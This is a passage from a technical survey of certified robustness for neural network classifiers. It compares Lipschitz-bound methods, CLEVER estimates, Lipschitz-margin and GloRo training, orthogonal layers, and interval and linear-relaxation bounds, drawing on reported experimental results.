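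For the network trained on the bound, the median certified radius was 1.02, which is 85 times that of the ordinary network. Most of this increase came from the bound becoming tighter. The median ratio of DeepFool's perturbation to the certified radius was 1.72, which puts a typical perturbation at about 1.75, only 1.8 times the distance for the ordinary network. The tighter bound accounts for the remaining factor of about 47. The network also became more robust, since its median certified radius exceeds the distance at which DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network.

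Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured a network they had trained on adversarial perturbations. Its ratio at the last step was more than 2.4, so even exact local constants would have certified less than half the distance DeepFool needed. A local constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere near the image, and that slope may not lie on the path to the decision boundary.

All these ratios are calculated from lower bounds on the constants. Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise with a length of about 1 to each image 100 times and took the steepest gradient they found as that image's local constant. They used the largest local constant as the global one. The true constants may be larger, especially the global one, because the search stayed close to the data. If the ordinary network's true global constant were five times the estimate, the first ratio would fall to 8 and the second would rise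 to about 5.7.

The total of 82 doesn't depend on these estimates, because the constants cancel in the product of the three ratios, leaving a direct comparison between the certificate and the perturbation that DeepFool found. Since a better attack might find a shorter perturbation, the true gap between the certificate and the robust radius could be smaller than 82 but not larger.

A measurement like this applies to one set of weights. For the network trained on the bound, it shows that even a perfect certificate would typically increase the certified radius by a factor of at most about 1.7. It can't show whether training on a tighter bound would have produced a better network, because training adapts the weights to the bound it uses. A tighter bound might have allowed steeper slopes where they were useful, and so larger margins, but it might also have been harder to optimise. Testing this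 requires training networks of the same design on the same data with different bounds. Because training adapts the weights, a bound's looseness on an ordinary network is also a poor predictor of its looseness on a network trained with that bound.

### Tighter bounds on the same weights

Kuang and colleagues compared valid upper bounds for a three-layer digit classifier of width 100. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best way to rescale the units without changing the network's function lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer semidefinite method, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. The product bound was therefore at least about 1.5 times the true value, and rescaling alone achieved 54% of the reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the difference almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an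 adaptive optimiser.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends ECLipsE, which ignores biases, to account for them within a small region around an input. It gives a valid bound on the local Lipschitz constant for that region.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, which they had trained with a gradient penalty. They sampled 20 points from the range of valid inputs and computed local bounds for eight region sizes, from 1/2 down to 1/256. The certificate for each size is the smaller of the region's radius and the radius from the margin formula. Taking the largest of the eight certificates at each point gave a mean radius of 0.0122, compared with 0.0020 from the product bound, an improvement by a factor of 6.14.

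Local information accounted for the smaller part of this improvement. For the largest region, the method gave a bound of 59.96 at all 20 points, compared with a product bound of 236.4. That alone made the certificates 3.9 times as large. Shrinking the regions contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6. At one typical point, the bound fell from 59.96 for a radius of 1/2 to 34.9 for 1/64 and 6.1 for 1/256, but at the smallest size the region's radius limited the certificate to 0.0039.

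The certified radii are still small. On the MNIST test set, an attack of size 1/2, which is 41 times the mean certified radius, made the same network fail on only 4.25% of images. The attack result and the mean radius come from different inputs, so the factor of 41 doesn't measure the gap directly, but the comparison suggests that a large gap remains.

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared many methods on networks with random weights, scaling each layer to a norm between 0.8 and 2.5. The table gives their results for a ReLU network with 20 layers and 40 units per layer.

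| Method | Bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 5,187 | not given |
| ECLipsE, fast version | 50.8 | 0.03 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 10.9 | 32 |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 | 23 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 3.2 | 51 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version, radius 1 | 0.17 | 32 |

The bound in the last row holds only within a distance of 1 from one chosen input, whereas the others hold everywhere. The product bound is about 1,600 times the best global bound here. For networks of the same width, this ratio was 6 with five layers and about 11,500 with 25 layers. The fast version of ECLipsE removes most of the excess with very little computation, because it uses a formula at each layer instead of solving an optimisation problem.

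In another random network, with 30 layers of 128 units, the local bound depended strongly on the size of the region. The product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate local bound was about 85,000 for a radius of 1/5 and 0.009 for a radius of 1/25. For a radius of 1/3,125 it matched the network's slope at the centre, 0.0015, which is the lowest value any valid bound could have. These networks show how the methods behave as depth and region size change, but they are untrained, so their gaps may be very different from those of useful classifiers.

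### Deeper networks and transformers

For deep trained networks, the ratios can be far larger than for the digit classifiers. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared product bounds with local estimates for ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer image network. They used gradient ascent, as many attacks do, to search for the steepest local change within a distance of 0.15 of an input. The estimate was 235, while the product bound was 2.34 × 10¹⁰, about 100 million times as large. An excess of only 18% in each of the 110 layers would compound to that factor.

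Their ratio compares a global bound with a local estimate, so it combines two of the steps that Tsuzuku and colleagues separated. Part of the factor of 100 million may therefore come from steep slopes far from the data. The search can also miss the steepest local change, which is why Delattre and colleagues warn against using the local estimates directly for certification.

The product bounds also ranked the networks differently from the local estimates. Delattre and colleagues trained further copies of ResNet-110 on images with added random noise, which encourages a network's output to change slowly as its input changes. With the strongest noise, the local estimate fell from 235 to 3.8, but the product bound rose to 1.32 × 10¹¹. Someone who compared only the product bounds would conclude that training with noise had made the network more sensitive.

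The same comparison gives a much smaller gap for LiResNet, an image network designed to control its Lipschitz constant layer by layer. Without noise, its local estimate was 22 and its product bound was 37. With noise, both figures fell and the gap narrowed, reaching 4.8 and 6 at the strongest level tested. Like the small network trained on its bound, LiResNet shows that the product bound can be fairly tight when the network's design or training limits it.

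Kuang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the product bound was loose by a factor of about 10² in one case and more than 10²⁰ in another. The small digit classifiers and LiResNet fall below this range, and ResNet-110 falls inside it. These factors aren't directly comparable, because some studies divide by a measured slope and others by a tighter bound. Still, very large factors generally come from deep networks whose training didn't control the bound.

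Transformers, the networks behind language models, have only recently become part of this work. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports models whose Lipschitz bounds hold throughout training. A small model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on held-out Shakespeare text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, the larger model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a margin of 10, that bound would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶³.

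Switching from AdamW, a common optimiser, to Muon, whose weight updates have a fixed spectral norm, also lowered the bound without changing performance.

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper bound on the true constant, and without a lower bound to compare it with, there is no way to tell how loose it is. For the same reason, the drop from 39.4% to 21% has two possible explanations. Predicting text well may require a large true constant, or the loose bound may have excluded accurate models whose true constants were small.

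### CLEVER and other sampled estimates

Sampled slopes help measure how loose a bound is, but a radius computed from them can be too large because a sample can miss the steepest point. CLEVER is designed to correct for this by estimating how much steeper the network is than the samples show.

CLEVER scores an image against one rival class using the difference between the predicted class's score and the rival's. Weng and colleagues sampled 1,024 random points around the image, computed the gradient of this difference at each point and kept the largest gradient norm. They repeated this 500 times, so a single CLEVER score took 512,000 gradients. A theorem about extreme values allows only three types of distribution for the maxima of large samples, if the maxima settle into a distribution at all. Because the gradient norm of a Lipschitz function is bounded, Weng and colleagues fitted the type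 with an upper limit, the reverse Weibull distribution. They used that limit as the local Lipschitz constant and divided the score difference at the image by it to get a radius.

The fitted distribution passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images. But the test compares the distribution only with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that every sample missed. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values, so even half a million sampled points cover very little of the space.

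Some of the CLEVER scores that Weng and colleagues reported can't be lower bounds. They ran a strong ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner on three ImageNet networks and counted the images whose score exceeded the adversarial perturbation found. When the attack aimed for the least likely class, this happened for 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and 25% on Inception-v3. These scores are definitely too high, and others may be too, since the attack can miss shorter perturbations. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small. In the same tests, no score exceeded the perturbations measured in ℓ∞.

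Even the average score sometimes exceeded the average perturbation the attack needed. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average ℓ2 score against the second most likely class was 0.599, but the attack needed an average perturbation of 0.262. An older method, which estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of sampled points, did much worse. On one digit classifier, its average estimate of the radius was 52, while the attack needed 2.3.

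Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed an example in which CLEVER fails completely. The example starts with a fragile network and adds a first step that rounds each input pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the predictions, so the network remains fragile. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random sample almost never lands on a jump. CLEVER therefore computes gradients of zero and rates the network as perfectly robust.

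A staircase with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow addressed this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then has a Lipschitz constant, though an enormous one. Suppose the ramps take up a trillionth of each step. If we draw 512,000 samples of a 784-pixel image, there is only about a 0.04% chance that any pixel lands on a ramp. The product bound would include the slope of the ramps and give a valid certificate, but one so small that it would be nearly useless.

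Goodfellow also argued that similar failures can happen by accident. Because computers round numbers, the computed gradient of a unit on a nearly flat part of its activation function may be exactly zero. CLEVER can't detect this, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. If the network contains a staircase, the designer can apply it when computing the class scores but ignore it when computing gradients, since its output is close to its input. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images and two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. The preprocessing no longer made the network appear more robust. Against a random rival class, the average CLEVER score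 was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 after reducing the colour depth to three bits, and 0.278 after JPEG compression.

This solves the staircase problem when the designer knows about the staircase, and Goodfellow had already accepted it as a possible remedy. It doesn't help with numerical failures that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't explain the errors on Inception-v3, which had no staircase or other defence to hide its gradients.

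## Training experiments with Lipschitz penalties and constraints

A bound that is loose on an ordinary network can become much tighter when training penalizes or constrains it. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this in a small digit classifier, where the overestimate fell from about 40 times to 1.4 times. But training can also tighten a bound by making the classifier less accurate.

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST. They added λ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ to the loss, where ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ is the product bound and λ is a chosen weight. A small λ enlarged the region they could certify, but a larger one lowered accuracy on unperturbed images and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images. The spacing of the data allows an ℓ2 radius of about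 2.03 for 95% of the images, well above what they could certify. Extra layers helped only mildly in ℓ2, and the ℓ∞ penalty was hard to optimise in deeper networks.

Part of this ceiling came from the bound. In ℓ∞, Huster and colleagues got better results when they penalised a bound that treats the two layers together. Another part may come from penalising a bound at all, because a network can lower its penalty without becoming more robust.

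### Putting the certificate into the loss

Halving every score halves L and the penalty on it, but leaves every certificate unchanged. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, avoids rewarding this rescaling by building the certificate formula into the loss. For each training image, the method adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is a target radius chosen by the user, and then computes the usual log-loss. After this addition, the correct class has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certificate of radius c.

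Suppose a digit recogniser gives the correct class, "7", a score of 4.1, and gives "1" and "9" scores of 3.0 and 1.0. If its Lipschitz constant is L = 2, the certified radius is 1.1/(2√2) ≈ 0.39, which is below the target of c = 0.5. The method adds 1.41 to the scores of the wrong classes during training, so the scores become 4.1, 4.41 and 2.41, and "1" now has the highest. The table compares three losses for this image as the network changes. The bare penalty is L/2.

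| Change to the network | Log-loss | Log-loss plus L/2 | Lipschitz-margin loss | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| All scores doubled | 0.11 | 2.11 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| All scores halved | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| L halved, scores unchanged | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Doubling the scores lowers the plain loss and halving them lowers the penalised loss, but neither changes robustness. Rescaling alone cannot bring the Lipschitz-margin loss below 0.93, so training has to increase the margin relative to L to lower it further. Once the certificate exceeds c, larger scores do lower the loss, so c acts as a target for the certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn against setting c too high, because the best network for a very large c is a constant function.

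Leino and colleagues instead train networks, called GloRo Nets, with an extra output class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, under a perturbation of size ε. With a single constant L for the whole network, this is the runner-up's score plus √2·ε·L. In the example with ε = 0.5, it is 3.0 + 1.41 = 4.41, which is higher than the 4.1 for "7", so the network abstains. If L were halved, it would be 3.71, and the network would predict "7" with a guarantee. Training uses ordinary log-loss on all the outputs. Since the extra class is never the right answer, the loss penalises correct predictions that the network can't certify. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant with two terms, one for accuracy and one for the difference between the outputs with and without the extra class.

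Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo use the same kind of bound but can give quite different results. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares them on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer ReLU network. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training and 49.3% for GloRo. GloRo was also more accurate on unperturbed images.

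Both methods re-estimate L after every update using power iteration, which approaches a layer's norm from below, so the estimate can be too small. An underestimate lets the network grow steep in directions the estimate has missed. With two iterations from a random start at each step, one of Huang and colleagues' networks reached 76.7% accuracy on unperturbed images but a certified accuracy of only 0.5%. Certified accuracy was 51.6% with ten iterations, and 54.3% with two iterations starting from the vector saved at the previous pass.

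The final certificate needs a true upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove an error limit for power iteration that holds with a probability of at least 20% for one random start. With 20 independent starts, the chance that it fails for all of them is at most about 1%. A full singular value decomposition is an alternative. Later checks found flaws in GloRo's reference implementation, including at this step.

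### Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal layers

Other methods fix L in advance. They leave the training parameters θ free and compute the weights from them with a formula that keeps the layer's norm at or below 1. The formulas differ in what they guarantee:

| Layer | Weights | Exact | Approximate or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | Orthogonality | Convolutions are orthogonal only with wrap-around edges |
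| Skew-orthogonal | exp(A), with the same A | Orthogonality of the full series | The program cuts the series off |
| Almost-orthogonal | θ with its columns rescaled | A norm of at most 1 | Singular values can be below 1 |
| Block reflector | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Orthogonality | One layer can't produce every orthogonal matrix |

The matrix A in the first two rows is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. With two inputs, A has a single free number a. For a = 0.5, the Cayley formula gives a rotation with entries ±0.8 and 0.6, which preserves every length. The exponential also gives a rotation, but only if the whole series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is summed. Stopping after A gives a matrix of norm 1.118, and stopping after A²/2 gives 1.008. Both norms exceed 1, so a certificate that assumed L = 1 would be slightly too large.

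Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, point to this problem in skew-orthogonal convolutions. They also found that another method, LOT, loses orthogonality for some starting weights because it computes a matrix square root by successive approximation. Their block reflector layer needs no such approximation. With one column in V, the layer is a reflection, and with more it reflects several directions at once.

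An almost-orthogonal layer divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values of its inner products with all the columns, including itself. Suppose θ has three columns of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each column has inner products of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the sum is 2 and the layer divides by √2. The layer's norm is then 0.87, because taking absolute values ignores some cancellation. The certified bound of 1 is therefore valid but loose, and over ten such layers the signal could shrink to about a quarter of its size. In practice, training seems to remove most of this slack. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which such layers end up nearly orthogonal.

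For convolutions, the Cayley and block reflector methods apply their formulas to the small matrix at each spatial frequency. This gives exact orthogonality without the √n factor that Parseval training needs, but requires Fourier transforms in every layer. Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros first and crop the result, which cannot increase the norm.

Orthogonal layers can make the product bound exact. If every weight matrix is square and orthogonal, and every activation only reorders values or flips their signs, as MaxMin does, then near almost any input the network is a single orthogonal map, which stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1. The product bound, the global constant and the local constants all equal 1, so no other method of bounding L can give a tighter result. This leaves open how useful a classifier such layers can represent, and whether training finds it.

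### Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt's optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, so the model needs no formula for turning free parameters into orthogonal weights. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues instead keep only the part of the gradient tangent to that set, turn it into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and replace the weight matrix W with W·exp(Δ). The result is orthogonal because W is orthogonal and so is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix.

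Computing the exact exponential at every step takes too long, so Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the update Δ has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, and add further terms for larger updates. Below that threshold, the short series stretches lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. To stop such errors from accumulating, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data. Rounding may matter more, because they trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

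According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet found a way to take such steps on a convolution kernel, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, moves some of them one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. Hu and colleagues prove that, with wrap-around edges, a single-channel kernel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign, so little is lost by using shifts instead of single-channel convolutions. LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which does not increase the Lipschitz bound.

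### Training on tighter bounds

Local bounds are another way to tighten the product bound. Huang and colleagues compute one for each training image. They first find the range of values each unit can take when the image changes by up to ε. If a unit's output is constant over that range, they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. They then multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. To make more units constant, they cap each ReLU at a learned maximum and add a loss term that pushes the units' inputs below zero or above the cap.

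An example from their paper has two weight matrices equal to diag(3, 2, 1), an output layer (1, 1, 1) and ReLUs capped at 1. The product bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. At the input (1, −1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the first unit in the first layer receives about 3 and stays at its cap, while the second receives about −2 and stays at zero. Only the third unit can vary, in this layer and the next, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. With uncapped ReLUs, the first unit would vary too, and the bound would be 12.7.

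On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues started from a network trained with BCP, an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz bound with interval bounds. The network's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 51.3%, and applying the local bound after training raised it to 51.8%. Training with the local bound from the start raised certified accuracy to 54.3% and accuracy on unperturbed images from 65.7% to 70.7%. For this new network, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, so the other 3.3% needed the local bound. The gain was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where adding the local bound to GloRo with ReLU units left certified accuracy at 13.2%.

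Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, tighten the bound differently. Like Hein and Andriushchenko, they bound the slope of each score difference separately and divide each lead by its own constant. In the digit example, "7" leads "1" by 1.1 and "9" by 3.1. Suppose these leads can change by at most 2 and 8 per unit of distance. The two radii are then 0.55 and 0.39, so the certificate is 0.39, and the nearest boundary the bounds allow is with "9", even though "9" has the lowest score. A single constant would have to cover the slope of 8 and would certify only 1.1/8 ≈ 0.14.

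Fazlyab and colleagues add a smooth version of this minimum to the loss for every image the network classifies correctly, with more weight on small radii. They bound the slopes with the loop transformation, which can run on much larger networks than LipSDP can. They report competitive or better results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Because the method changes both the loss and the bound, those overall results don't show how much the tighter bound contributed.

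### The product bound with sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues keep the product bound but change the network so that the bound is likely to be tighter. Their activation turns each value x into two, λcos(x/λ) and λsin(x/λ), where λ is a learned positive number. The slopes of the two outputs are −sin(x/λ) and cos(x/λ), and their squares add up to 1. The activation therefore preserves the length of every small change in its input, and no unit can go dead.

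The sine and cosine pair also makes biases unnecessary, because a sum of shifted sine waves, w₁sin(x + b₁) + w₂sin(x + b₂), always equals A·cos x + B·sin x for some A and B. If the two waves cancel, A and B are both zero, and so is the bound. A bound that ignores biases would miss this cancellation. The learned λ handles rescaling, because it changes the function without changing the bound.

To enforce a limit L*, Kuang and colleagues minimise the loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to L*, so μ grows while the bound is above L* and shrinks while it is below. Huster and colleagues had to guess a penalty weight, which this exponential method of multipliers makes unnecessary. The limit is not a hard constraint, and one of the ten final networks exceeded its limit by 0.23%.

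They trained classifiers on MNIST with hidden layers of width 100 and ten Lipschitz limits from 10 to 100. They compared their method with four architectures that meet the limit by construction, which use almost-orthogonal, CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers. CPL and SLL are residual layers of the kind Murari and colleagues analysed, and Sandwich layers cover exactly the weights that LipSDP would accept. They also trained a ReLU network with the same multiplier method to measure what the new activation adds. The table gives the training loss at five of the limits.

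| Limit | Sandwich | Almost-orthogonal | CPL | SLL | ReLU, product bound | Sine–cosine, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 59.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
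| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven highest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the other three. The ReLU network with the product bound did slightly better than Sandwich at the three highest limits, although Sandwich uses a much tighter bound. At a limit of 10, however, the ReLU network's loss was more than seven times Sandwich's. How much the product bound increases the loss therefore depends on how strict the limit is.

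These differences in loss correspond to smaller differences in robustness, because the log-loss is roughly e raised to minus the margin when one rival class dominates. At a limit of 100, the sine–cosine network's loss is 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's, but its margin is only about 5% larger, and either network would certify a typical radius of about 0.13. At a limit of 10, the estimated radius is 0.53 for the sine–cosine network and 0.57 for CPL. The largest certificates therefore come from the strict limits, where CPL did best. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, and Kuang and colleagues did not set out to improve it.

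A second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned measure of distance. The sine–cosine network reconstructed the training digits with 12% to 24% less error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other networks, including the MaxMin ones, clearly improved on the linear method. The ReLU network with the same multiplier training was often worse, so the gain here came from the sine–cosine activation.

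### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a brightness step. The table gives results for BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers, and for LipNeXt. The extra data are images from a diffusion model.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Extra data | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
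|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified accuracy.

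| Network on ImageNet | Parameters | Extra data | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt model leads BRONet by 3.6 points at 36/255 when neither is trained on extra data. With two million generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of the LipNeXt model, using less than a twentieth of the parameters.

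Several papers change one component at a time, or close to it, so we can roughly estimate how much each contributes to the gains. All figures below are for a radius of 36/255.

| Change | Comparison | Gain in certified accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Local bound applied after training | BCP network, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 |
| Local bound used in training | Four pairs of ReLU networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
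| MaxMin in place of ReLU | GloRo, CIFAR-10 | 9.1 |
| Best layer type in place of the worst | Seven types, CIFAR-10 with extra data | 1.9 |
| New loss | LiResNet, ImageNet | 1.3 |
| Four million generated images | LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8.3 |
| Four times the parameters | LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, no extra data | 2.0 |
| Twice the parameters | LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 with extra data | 2.5 |

The gains can't be added together because they start from different networks, but data and the activation clearly matter more than the method of bounding. MaxMin leaves the product bound unchanged and lets the network represent more functions within it, which fits the proofs about |x|. The seven layer types compared include LiResNet's own, which Lai and colleagues regularise through estimated norms instead of making them orthogonal, and which came within 0.2 points of the best. Memory limits forced Lai and colleagues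 to use fewer layers of some types, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

The new loss in the table is Lai and colleagues' logit annealing. It gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, on the reasoning that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give every image a large margin. It raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 from 0.258 to 0.284. A loss can also trade accuracy at one radius for accuracy at another. An almost-orthogonal network with 136 million parameters, trained without extra data, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than either LipNeXt model, but correctly classifies only 71.6% of unperturbed images.

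A larger model helps only when there is enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt model did better at radius 36/255 but worse at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. Adding data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

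## Training experiments with interval and convex bounds

In the Lipschitz experiments, training with a tighter bound usually helped slightly, but with interval bounds and convex relaxations, the loosest bound often produces the best network. These methods enclose the network's outputs over a region of perturbations, usually all those with ℓ∞ norm at most ε, instead of using a Lipschitz constant.

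### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each unit. If a layer's inputs lie within r of c in each coordinate, the outputs of x ↦ Wx + b lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. Computing these bounds takes only two matrix multiplications per layer. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval for its output. IBP certifies the image if the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

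Interval bounds account for biases and can detect dead units. They are exact for the pair y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). With x in [−1, 1], they give [0, 1000] for y and 0 for z. Even a semidefinite Lipschitz bound overestimates the pair's Lipschitz constant by a million.

However, interval bounds ignore dependencies between units. For example, if two units each compute ReLU(x), with x again in [−1, 1], both outputs lie in [0, 1], so IBP bounds their difference by [−1, 1], although it is always 0. The same problem occurs without any ReLU. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and back leaves it unchanged, but IBP doubles its width because it encloses each tilted square in an upright one.

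IBP training computes the log-loss using the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest scores they allow for the others. The result is an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation in the region can cause. The original method had to increase ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

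### Linear relaxations of a ReLU

Tighter methods bound each ReLU between two straight lines. Let the unit's input v lie between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on that range and needs no approximation. Otherwise it may switch, and the lowest straight line that stays above it runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), with slope λ = u/(u − l). The methods differ in the lower line:

- DeepZ uses λv, which is parallel to the upper line.
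- CROWN uses either 0 or v, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. It chooses 0 when −l ≥ u and v otherwise.

The method then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. This treats the linear layers exactly, so rotating a square and then rotating it back does not loosen the bounds.

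CROWN is tighter than DeepZ on most networks, but not all. For example, for x in [−1, 1], IBP bounds the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) by [−1, 1]. DeepZ places ReLU(x) between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so the x/2 terms cancel in the difference and leave [−1/2, 1/2], which is half as wide. CROWN has the same upper line but uses 0 as its lower line, so nothing cancels and the result is [−1, 1], the same as IBP's.

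No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than 1/2 here. The smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU on [−1, 1] is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0, the triangle allows any output between 0 and 1/2, and the two units need not take the same value. Salman and colleagues, who put these methods into a common framework in 2019, called this kind of limit a convex relaxation barrier.

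Verifiers can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. When x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, and when x is at least 0, both output x, so the linear method finds that their difference is exactly 0 in each case. One split is enough here, but a network with many undecided units may need exponentially many.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on a small convolutional digit classifier. To measure tightness, they took one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify at each radius, and computed the area under each curve. They then trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

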